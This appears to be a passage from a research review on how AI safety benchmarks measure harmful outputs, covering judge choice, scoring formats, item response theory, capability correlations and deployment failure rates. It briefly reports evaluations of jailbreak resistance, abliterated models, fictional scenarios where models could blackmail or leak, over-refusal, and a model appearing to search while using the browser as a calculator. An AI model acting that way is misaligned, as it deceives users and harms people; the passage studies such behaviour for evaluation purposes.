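The gaps in the first seven categories are too small to show a real difference. A single correlation of 0.84 across 13 models has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.95. Averaging over several pairs of tests narrows it only somewhat, because every pair uses the same models. The gaps in the last three are more than ten times as large and are more likely to be real.

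The check is also harder to pass with this group of models. Removing a model's refusals makes it less safe in nearly every category, so a test that ranks abliterated models correctly will produce similar rankings for fraud and malware. This raises the values in the second column even if the test has no fault.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by name, so the prompts under "privacy" may differ from test to test. They also read the prompts on which the rules' verdicts differed most. Some were questions about how data breaches or surveillance cameras can reveal private information. One rule would flag a substantive explanation, while another would flag only instructions that someone could follow. A more accurate judge would not remove this difference, since the rules define harm differently. A claim that a model is the safest on fraud has a fair chance of holding on another test,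 but anyone making the same claim about privacy should name the test it comes from.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found weaker agreement in a larger group of 53 models. Rankings from different refusal tests often had correlations close to zero, and some were negative. Test format partly explained the weak agreement. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, two tests ranked models more similarly if both used a language model as the judge. After the researchers accounted for this, tests of the same concept agreed no more than tests of different concepts.

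These correlations may be lower than Khan and Hadfield-Menell's partly because the larger study did not deliberately include abliterated models, which any test can easily separate from the rest. The larger study also grouped tests under broad headings, and its researchers point out that weak agreement may mean that a concept such as refusal has several parts, rather than that the tests are bad.

### A change of format

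*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examines how stable safety scores are, though harmful requests are not its main subject. Gringras registered the hypotheses and planned analysis for the main experiment before collecting data. The October 2026 version reports 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that make several calls to a model to complete one task.

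Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a question into parts and combines the answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It usually left the multiple-choice options out of the parts. Restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four of the five models Gringras retested, and none for the fifth.

Averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinions, the splitting scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

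In a separate experiment, Gringras then asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, collecting 4,400 responses. The design was fixed in advance but not preregistered. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher for bias, 5.7 for truthfulness and 19.6 for sycophancy. The leading model on sycophancy also changed. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 57% to 42% in multiple-choice form, and Opus won by 75% to 60% in open-ended form, though each figure comes from only 70 questions asked in two ways. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a judge model scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

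Gringras also estimated how reliable a single score would be if it combined all four tests in the main experiment. The measure is a generalizability coefficient:

G = σ²(models) / (σ²(models) + σ²(error))

The first variance comes from consistent differences between the models, and the second from the choice of particular tests and scaffolds. If G is close to 1, another selection of tests would rank the models in almost the same order. If it is close to 0, the ranking depends almost entirely on the selection.

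The estimate of G was 0.251. By Gringras's figures, consistent differences between models had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of tests and scaffolds moved a model's average by about 4.5. By the same calculation, G would rise to only 0.51 with 12 tests and 8 scaffolds.

However, this estimate uses only five models, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be nearly worthless or very good. Dropping the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58. Gringras concludes that the combined score should not determine whether a company releases a model. That is sensible because so little is known about the score's reliability, but the data do not establish that it is unreliable.

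The study bears only indirectly on counts of harmful outputs, because its tests cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal. Only 125 of its 2,617 questions are requests that a model should refuse. The gap between multiple-choice and open-ended formats also seldom affects harm catalogues, because most of them use open-ended prompts. It would matter to someone comparing a catalogue with a multiple-choice safety test.

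### Coarse comparisons survive

Defenders of harm tests can argue that these studies support the tests on the comparisons that matter most. No combination of prompts and rules made Gemma 2 look worse than the two stable abliterated models, and none of Zhang's wordings moved DeepSeek V3 out of last place. There is similar evidence for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that the choice of test changed the ranking of agents too, but that scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after adjustment for general knowledge. This is only modest support, because the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97) and the two measures overlap in content.

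The reply is right about large differences, which suggests that broad tiers would be a better way to present results. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of models for the German public sector, had one judge score the same answers ten times. The resulting uncertainty was about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models, so *MÖVE* recommends reading its rankings as tiers. Harm tests could do the same by placing one model above another only if it does better under every reasonable rule and prompt set tried. Gemma 2 would then rank above the two abliterated models, and the WiroAI finance model would share a tier with many others. But this would leave close comparisons undecided, and buyers often need those.

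Tiers do not help when a regulator sets a pass mark, because passing depends on the rate itself. China's technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* defines a "sampling qualified rate", the share of samples free of 31 listed risks. The Standardization Administration of China's standard of the same name (2025) took effect that November. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which publishes compliance guidance, a service must refuse at least 95% of 300 sampled questions that it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of 300 legitimate ones.

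Zhang's results illustrate how much such a limit depends on the judge, although HarmBench uses different questions and counts harmful responses instead of failures to refuse. If the limit were a 5% harmful-output rate, MiniMax M2 would pass under all 12 wordings, and DeepSeek V3 and GLM-5 would fail under all of them. GPT-4.1 would pass under eight, Kimi K2.5 under two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one. Sampling adds a smaller uncertainty. A service that fails to refuse 7% of all such questions would still pass a test of 300 about one time in ten.

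### What a published score has to disclose

Western rules rely more on general duties than on pass marks. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols. California's SB 53 and the AI risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, also emphasise evaluation. Khan and Hadfield-Menell object that such frameworks often don't specify what makes an evaluation valid, so developers can choose the prompts, judge and threshold behind their claims.

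Official guidance on testing is still incomplete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which called for comments on draft guidance in early 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The draft focuses on capabilities, as Princeton University researchers pointed out in a comment.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model and to check automatic scores against human judgements. It excludes refusal tests and measures of propensity, so it does not directly cover harmful-output rates. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that results hold outside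 the test, and a harmful-output rate alone can't establish that.

The experiments above suggest what a company should publish with a harmful-output rate in a system card:

- The source of the prompts, the number in each category, and the rate for each category. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a difference concerns copyright or weapons.
- The judge model and version, its settings and full instructions, and the threshold for calling a response harmful. In Zhang's experiment, changing the instructions alone moved one model's rate by 24 points.
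- The judge's error rates against human labels, measured on responses from the models in the comparison. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) ranked 21 judges on three sets of test cases, and ten of them moved at least four places from one set to another. It recommends checking a judge on at least two sets.
- The rates under at least one other reasonable scoring rule, so that readers can see if the order of the models changes.
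- Every harm test the company ran on the model, including those it decided not to report, and the reason for its choice.

Publishing the full details of a test would make it easier for developers to tune their models to it, which is why MLCommons keeps parts of AILuminate secret. A reasonable compromise is to give an independent auditor the full details and publish only the parts that don't need to stay secret. The auditor could then rescore stored responses with a second scoring rule to check whether the ranking depends on the judge, without needing new access to the models.

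The last item on the list matters most when a company reports on its own model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to disclose selectively and recommends outside audits, among other checks. The developer of the WiroAI finance model, for example, could have run all 20 combinations that Khan and Hadfield-Menell used for their rankings and published accurate numbers from only the best one, which would put the model nine places higher than the worst combination would.

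A checklist such as *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which helps developers find gaps in their documentation, would not necessarily reveal the other 19 results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that developers specify their evaluation protocol in advance. If a company registers its prompts, judge and threshold with an auditor before testing a model, it can't choose among the results afterwards without the auditor noticing.

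## Whether a single safety score measures a single attribute

Two models with the same harmful-output rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose a test consists of 200 direct harmful requests, 100 harmful requests that come with background material, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two hypothetical models give this many safe responses:

| | Direct (200) | With background (100) | Copyright (100) | Total |
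|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 190 | 90 | 40 | 320 (80%) |
| Model D | 150 | 75 | 95 | 320 (80%) |

Both score 80%, but Model D complies with 50 of the direct requests and Model C with 10. Someone who read 80% as a general tendency to refuse would wrongly expect the two models to be equally likely to help with fraud. Premise 4, that the score measures one attribute, rules out cases like this, because if a single tendency determined every response, models with equal totals would also do about equally well on each type of request.

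### HELM Safety and HarmBench

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, gives each model one overall score, which is the plain average of its scores on five datasets (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). BBQ has multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt harmful requests. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The other two are HarmBench and Anthropic's red-teaming records from 2022. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate the responses to everything except BBQ. The overall score therefore combines unbiased answers, refusals of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones. Kaiyom and colleagues wrote at the launch that the leaderboard can't be used to designate any model as safe, and that the high scores at the top might already indicate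 saturation.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has three types of text request, in the same proportions as the example above: 200 standard requests, which are short and direct; 100 contextual requests, which include supporting detail so that a search engine is unlikely to supply the answer; and 100 requests for copyrighted text. HELM Safety uses these 400 and leaves out the 110 requests that come with images.

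In October 2026 Stewart and colleagues published an audit of whether this leaderboard's refusal scores measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used the stored responses of 81 models, the newest from November 2025. Four of the datasets could plausibly measure such a tendency: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, the Anthropic records and the harmful part of XSTest. The last three were saturated, with mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 0.67, separated the models well enough for a closer analysis.

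Saturated datasets still count towards the overall average. The five datasets have equal weight, so a 10-point lead on HarmBench becomes a 2-point lead overall if two models tie on the other four.

Whether HarmBench is saturated depends on which models one wants to compare. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, which draws on the same 81 models, lists it as saturated. In Stewart and colleagues' data, the 33 models with openly available weights passed 51% of the items on average, while the 21 OpenAI models passed 87% and the 11 Anthropic models 89%. HarmBench scores can therefore separate weak models from strong ones, but they leave much less room to separate two leading commercial models. The leaderboard will not catch up with newer models, because its maintainers stopped adding evaluations on June 1, 2026, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

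### Item response theory

If some models did well on weapons requests and badly on fraud requests, and others did the reverse, that would be evidence that the two topics measure different attributes. A difference in pass rates is not. A model may pass 90% of fraud requests and 60% of weapons requests simply because the weapons requests are harder to handle safely.

Psychologists developed item response theory to separate these possibilities in tests for people. Here the AI models are the test-takers, each request is an item, and a safe response counts as a pass. Each model has an ability, θ, which in this setting means how strongly it tends to give safe responses. Researchers usually set the scale so that the average model has an ability of 0 and a model one standard deviation above the average has an ability of 1. Each item has two properties. Its difficulty, b, is the ability at which a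 model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The formula is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a model has an ability of 1 and an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2, the model passes with a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. On a second item with the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, the probability is 0.62. A weaker model with an ability of −1 would pass these items with probabilities of 0.12 and 0.38. The two models' pass probabilities differ by 76 percentage points on the first item and 24 on the second, so the first gives much more information about which model is better.

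The formula also shows why saturated tests give little information. If the first item's difficulty were −3, the stronger model would pass almost every time and the weaker one 98% of the time. A tester would need hundreds of such items to tell the two models apart.

A short test can provide most of the information that a long one does, because some items are much more informative than others. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) chose each item to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. About ten items were enough to produce a ranking that had a correlation of at least 0.92 with the full HarmBench ranking. A catalogue with hundreds of prompts may therefore contain far less independent information about a model than its size suggests.

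### One ability or several

The formula above gives each model a single ability. Stewart and colleagues compared it with versions that give each model several. One version has separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright requests, and another has one for each of HarmBench's seven topics, such as cybercrime and misinformation. They hid a fifth of the 81 models' responses, fitted each version to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones, repeating this five times with different responses hidden.

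They measured the predictions by log-loss. For each hidden response, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the version had given to what actually happened, and the final figure is the average. Lower is better. Raising e to the power of minus the log-loss converts it into a typical probability:

| Prediction | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual response |
|---|---|---|
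| A 67% chance of passing for every response | 0.634 | 53% |
| One ability, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, by topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row is a baseline that ignores both the model and the item. Using three abilities predicted better than using one in all five rounds, but going from the baseline to one ability improved the predictions about five times as much as going from one ability to three. Some of that first improvement comes from knowing which items are difficult, but a single ability is clearly a useful summary. Stanford AIMS Lab's analysis supports this. It used a simple one-ability version and reports an AUC of 0.924 on hidden responses, which means that a randomly chosen pass has a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail 92% of the time.

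The single ability mainly fails to account for the copyright items. Stewart and colleagues estimate that models' abilities on standard and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, while copyright ability correlates at only 0.451 with standard and 0.603 with contextual. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never memorised a novel can't recite it, so it passes without refusing anything. The judges may also contribute to the low correlations. HELM Safety relies on the opinions of two judge models, whereas Mazeika and colleagues check copyright responses with a program that detects the protected text itself.

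To see whether copyright explained the whole result, Stewart and colleagues removed those 100 items and compared models with one and two abilities. The two-ability model still predicted better in every round, with a log-loss of 0.278 compared with 0.293. It typically gave the observed response a probability of 76%, compared with 75% for the one-ability model. The difference is small, so treating refusal as one attribute is a reasonable approximation for standard and contextual requests.

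That last check also calls for caution because the fitting program apparently missed the best solution for the one-ability version with both difficulty and discrimination. On the full data, that version had a log-loss of 0.470, compared with a much better 0.330 for a simpler version in which all items have the same discrimination. According to the paper's fit statistics, the simpler version also fitted better on the responses used to estimate it. The fuller version should fit those responses at least as well, because it can copy the simpler one by setting all discriminations equal. In addition, 81 models are very few for estimating 398 discriminations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that such estimates are usually unstable without extra constraints. When they fitted HarmBench without these constraints on two separate halves of their models, the 25 most discriminating items in one half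 kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other.

The main result holds despite this problem, because three abilities still beat one by 0.263 to 0.330 if all items have the same discrimination. The check without copyright lacks this support. Its one-ability comparison used the version with the problem, so its small gap could come partly from the fitting.

### Equal totals, different developers

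Stewart and colleagues also tested the single score a second way. If one tendency determines every response, two models with the same ability should have the same chance of passing any item, whichever company built them. Psychologists check tests for people in the same way, for example by comparing how men and women of equal overall ability do on each question. An item shows differential item functioning if equally able groups perform differently on it. One group can still be better overall without an item showing this, because the comparison is only between test-takers of equal ability.

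The researchers sorted the models into three bands of estimated ability and compared OpenAI's models with Anthropic's within each band. They then simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference, and set a threshold for the gap between developers so that only 5% of the simulations would have any item above it. In the real data, 13 of the 398 items exceeded the threshold.

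Matching models on ability for the relevant type of request reduced the 13 items to 1. Models C and D show how this can happen. They have the same total score, so matching on the total pairs them even though they differ sharply on almost every copyright item. Matching on copyright ability would not pair them. If one company's models tend to resemble C and another's tend to resemble D, matching on the single score makes a difference across a whole type of request look like separate differences on individual items.

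The drop from 13 to 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. The finer matching estimates copyright ability from the same copyright items it then tests, so it can hide a real difference between the companies, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge. Matching by topic also left two flagged items, both about cybercrime. The original 13 may have been inflated because models from one company share much of their training, so the 21 OpenAI models are not independent of one another.

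The audit was also limited to the 81 models that happened to be on the leaderboard. A response passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score, so a mildly flawed answer and a complete set of harmful instructions both counted as failures. One judge, GPT-4o, is an OpenAI model, and the study did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring. The evidence does show that a HarmBench total does not measure refusal alone, but it does not establish that there are exactly three attributes, since assuming three abilities predicts about as well as assuming seven.

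### Eight tests together

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for separate attributes across whole tests. They collected responses from 192 models on eight safety tests and estimated each model's ability on each test. They then applied factor analysis to the 134 models with complete scores, to find a small number of underlying scores, called factors, that could account for the correlations between tests. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

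The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has the clearest meaning. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones that look harmful.

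The other two factors are harder to interpret. AdvBench groups with a set of health questions, not with HarmBench as one would expect from a set of direct harmful requests. AdvBench and the health questions are the only two tests scored by searching for fixed phrases. Do-Not-Answer, another refusal test, groups with a test of truthfulness, and both use small trained scoring programs. All four tests in the strictness group use language models as judges. The three factors coincide exactly with the three scoring methods, so some of the apparent structure may come from the scoring. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their names for the factors are summaries, not validated constructs. The trade-off between strictness and over-refusal is better supported because it appears among tests scored by the same method.

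### A safety score as an index

A defender of HELM Safety can accept all of this and reply that an overall score was never meant to measure one attribute. A consumer price index combines bread, rent and train fares, and it is useful without anyone assuming that one hidden quantity drives all three. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives this reply some support, noting that safety tests address varied kinds of harm and not a single underlying competence. On this view, the low correlation between copyright and the rest is not a defect in the overall score.

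The reply is sound, but the makers of a score then have to justify its weights. Statisticians can defend the weights in a price index because they come from what households spend. HELM Safety gives each of its five datasets equal weight, so multiple-choice questions about stereotypes count as much as everything in HarmBench. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench and so a twentieth of the overall score. These weights may be acceptable for some purpose, but they follow from how many datasets the makers chose and how many requests each contains, and someone worried about weapons has no reason to adopt them.

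Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that evaluators should justify the weights in any combined score, and point out that a plain average counts a behaviour twice if two similar tests measure it. Suppose a developer makes a model stricter. Its HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores each rise by 6 points, and its score for answering harmless requests falls by 9. The average of the three tests rises by 1 point, since (6 + 6 − 9) / 3 = 1, so the new model counts as safer. If the evaluator first merges the two refusal tests because they measure nearly the same thing, the average falls by 1.5 points and the new model counts as less safe.

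Equal weights also don't give datasets equal influence over a ranking. A dataset that nearly every model passes adds nearly the same amount to every score. Nearly every model now passes three of HELM Safety's refusal sets, so HarmBench affects the order of the models far more than its one-fifth weight suggests.

An index also supports fewer conclusions. Just as a rise in the price index does not mean that bread costs more, a higher safety index does not mean that a model refuses fraud requests more reliably. That claim requires the score for fraud, and the previous comparisons of tests suggest that even scores for the same harm can conflict.

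### Do safety scores track general capability?

A total that doesn't isolate a tendency to refuse might largely reflect how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about safety tests in general. The title is their word for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. If a safety score rises whenever a company trains a larger model, the company can report a safer model without doing any safety work.

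Their method had three steps. First, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and standardised each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Second, they combined the 12 scores into one:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is the model's standardised score on one test, and each w is a weight. Principal component analysis chooses the weights so that the combined score varies as much as possible between models. This score captured 70.8% of the variance across the 12 tests, whereas the first factor in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety tests explained 47%. The methods and models differ, but capability tests seem to have much more in common with one another than safety tests do. Third, Ren and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety test.

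Ren and colleagues regarded correlations below 40% as low. Capability correlated at 78.7% with MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and at 62.1% with Chatbot Arena ratings. The 12 capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so on this evidence MT-Bench and Arena look like two more capability tests. The team chose them because researchers often use them to measure alignment with human preferences. But people prefer answers from a more capable model. Neither test counts harmful outputs, so the same correlations may not hold for tests that do, such as HarmBench.

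Evidence on harmful requests is weaker and more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that resistance to jailbreaks did not depend on model size. In HELM Safety's launch results, the smaller of two Llama 3 models scored 0.727 on HarmBench and the larger scored 0.640, and GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026) tested the link between capability and safety on newer models, measuring capability with two tests of academic knowledge. Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, capability had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). In a larger group of 41, the correlation was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60. The study also placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. At first, more capable models seemed worse at avoiding these actions (−0.44), but in a group of 40 models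 the correlation shrank to −0.16. Both differences between the first and larger groups are small enough that they could be due to chance. The researchers planned the larger comparisons after seeing the first results, so these figures are best treated as exploratory.

The same study shows that the link between a safety score and capability can depend on how the score is calculated. R-Judge asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and label each one safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that models labelled correctly barely correlated with MMLU, one of the knowledge tests (0.16). When the researchers averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the correlation was 0.71. Some link with capability is expected on R-Judge, because spotting a dangerous action in a long record takes understanding. But the 0.16 came from 20 models, and among the first nine the correlation had been 0.85.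 Correlations from a couple of dozen models, including those from HarmProfile, therefore deserve little confidence.

Even a strong correlation between safety and capability scores would not prove that a safety test measures only capability. The companies that can afford the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, so both scores could rise together for different reasons. *Safety, or Just Capability?* found that models with similar capability differed in safety depending on who made them. After an adjustment for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half of the variation in how they ranked on resisting jailbreaks. These shares are rough because there were only a few models per developer, but they suggest that a company's training methods matter a good deal. Ren and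 colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability. That would be useful if readers treated a high correlation as a reason to investigate the test rather than as proof that it measures only capability.

### Reading the rate beside capability

The need to measure capability is clearest for models that a company has trained further for its own purposes. In June 2026 Vishnubhotla and colleagues argued that measuring such a model's safety means little without also measuring what the model can still do. They trained four small models on ordinary material, such as school mathematics and science questions, then gave them 1,840 harmful requests.

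One of the four, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had 27% of its responses flagged as harmful before the extra training. The figure was 49% after training on multiple-choice science questions and 5% after training on true-or-false questions. Both datasets teach a model to answer with a single letter or word, so the rates may largely reflect Llama Guard's unreliable classifications of meaningless replies. They are therefore weak evidence that training on science questions makes a model more harmful or that training on true-or-false questions makes it safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether the responses are coherent before interpreting the rate. One way is to measure perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model.

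Their results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters illustrate why accuracy belongs next to the rate too. They trained it on mathematics problems in the ordinary way and with SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve a model's earlier safety training:

| Version of the model | Mathematics problems solved | Responses flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary training | 68.5% | 6.9% |
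| SafeLoRA, version with the fewest flags | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |

The third version has the lowest harmful-output rate, but it has lost most of the improvement in mathematics that the training was meant to produce. The fourth keeps nearly all of that improvement and gave only about a dozen more harmful responses out of 1,840, a difference that could be chance. A company that wanted a mathematics tutor would do better with the fourth.

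## From a rate on a test to harm in use

Suppose one model complies with harmful test requests less often than another, and the prompts, judge and score are all sound. The first model will do less harm of the tested kinds only if premise 5 also holds: a higher rate on the test means more harm in use. Test makers don't send requests in the proportions that users do, and an answer the judge flags may not be one that anyone could act on.

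### Likelihood and severity

Safety engineers treat risk as the likelihood of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. In the earlier formula, expected harm = N × r × h, the number of harmful answers (N × r) stands for likelihood and h for severity. A harmful-output rate estimates r, but not N or h.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety tests. Of these, 81% look only for harms that their makers defined in advance, and only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. For 79%, the main or only result is the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Just 36 tests distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Without such a reason, a reader can't tell whether a response graded 4 is twice as harmful as one graded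 2 or a thousand times as harmful. Yu and colleagues coded the tests by hand and describe their counts as indicative, not exact.

They illustrate the role of severity by estimating what copyright violations might cost a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright requests under one type of jailbreak. Yu and colleagues combine this with the share of real queries that look like jailbreaks (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and a typical court award of $31,591:

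0.006 × 0.01 × 0.002 × 3,650,000 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

The company's estimated loss ranges from about $150, with an unusually small award of $345, to about $1.3 million, with an unusually large award of $2.9 million. Halving the failure rate would make little difference compared with that range. The estimate is very rough because nobody knows what share of jailbreak attempts concern copyright, and it excludes the harm to authors.

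### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Yu and colleagues recommend adjusting test results for how common each kind of request is:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using its refusal rates on AIR-Bench. The shares of requests come from WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Two of the four results in their summary table do not follow from its inputs:

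| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Printed result | Recomputed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

In the printed results, violence is almost ten times as frequent as sexual content. When the results are recomputed, sexual content is about six times as frequent as violence. The summary table apparently has both the refusal rates and the results under the wrong headings, judging by the paper's appendix, where the refusal rate is 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. Those rates give results of 0.0115 and 0.0012, respectively. Sexual content is more frequent whichever way the refusal rates are assigned.

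This is still only an estimate of N × r. If a harmful answer about violence or extremism does more than about ten times as much damage as one with sexual content, violence and extremism are the greater risk. The calculation also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, and that each heading covers the same content in both sources. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and offer the figures as orders of magnitude.

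They also write that the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but not necessarily for the total across categories. In their data, Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85.1% of requests across the four categories, and Llama 3 8B refuses 82.9%. But Opus is weaker on sexual content, by far the most common of the four. Adding up the estimated frequencies gives about 20 harmful responses per 1,000 real requests for Opus, despite its higher average refusal rate, and 14 for Llama.

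### Equal failure rates, unequal numbers of users

The number of requests depends on how many people use a product as well as on what they ask. Yu and colleagues built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. A judge model rated the responses on five counselling skills. Its ratings matched an expert's exactly on 77% of 30 items. For scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused an injury, they report these estimates:

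| Model | Reach among teenagers | Rated below "good" | Conversations per month | Estimated burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 12.5% | 46,200 | 15,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 2,300 | 1,200 |

Yu and colleagues calculate the burden by multiplying the number of conversations by the severity of the scenarios and by how far the responses fell short. It is an index of potential harm, not a count of teenagers who were hurt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 failed equally often, but they estimated that Sol's burden was about 14 times as large, mainly because Sol has about 20 times the reach.

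The difference between 14 and 20 arises because Claude Sonnet 5's responses fell further short on average, making its burden per conversation about one and a half times GPT-5.6 Sol's. If both had 46,200 conversations a month, Claude Sonnet 5 would have the larger burden, at about 24,000. A health agency deciding where to act first would want the total burden, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation.

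All these numbers are rough because they rest on an estimate that 5.4 million American teenagers have asked AI for mental-health advice, an assumed number of conversations per month, and survey data on how common each problem is. The results for a third model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, are also inconsistent. Its reach of 10% implies about 7,800 conversations, but the table lists 14,000.

### Failures in real conversations

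An AI company can count failures in its own traffic instead of estimating them from a test. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. A judge model labelled the responses. The researchers compared the results with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test that, like the Production Benchmarks, consists of real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. These are the figures for GPT-5.4 in five of the nine categories:

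| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

GPT-5.4 failed two and a half times as often on violence as on sexual content in the test, but in use, failures involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. It had no failures involving non-violent wrongdoing in the test, but at the rate in the table, a service that gives 100 million responses a day would produce about 11,400 such failures daily.

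Premise 5 is about comparing models, so it matters more whether a change in the test score predicts a change in use. Williams and colleagues made 27 such comparisons, covering nine categories and three upgrades from one GPT-5 model to the next. The test score moved in the same direction as the rate in use in 16 comparisons, moved in the opposite direction in eight, and did not change in three. Tossing a coin would predict the direction correctly in 12 of the 24 comparisons where the score changed, on average. When GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1, failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the test but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 in use. The new model may not have caused that rise, because the requests and the product around the model can change at the same time. The comparisons also cover only one company and a test with a known selection bias, so another catalogue might predict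 better or worse.

Williams and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures before a release. They cut off real conversations with the previous model after a user's message, had the new model write the next response, and counted the failures. This correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 comparisons. But it predicted GPT-5.4's actual rates across 20 kinds of misbehaviour no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the judge found 35.2.

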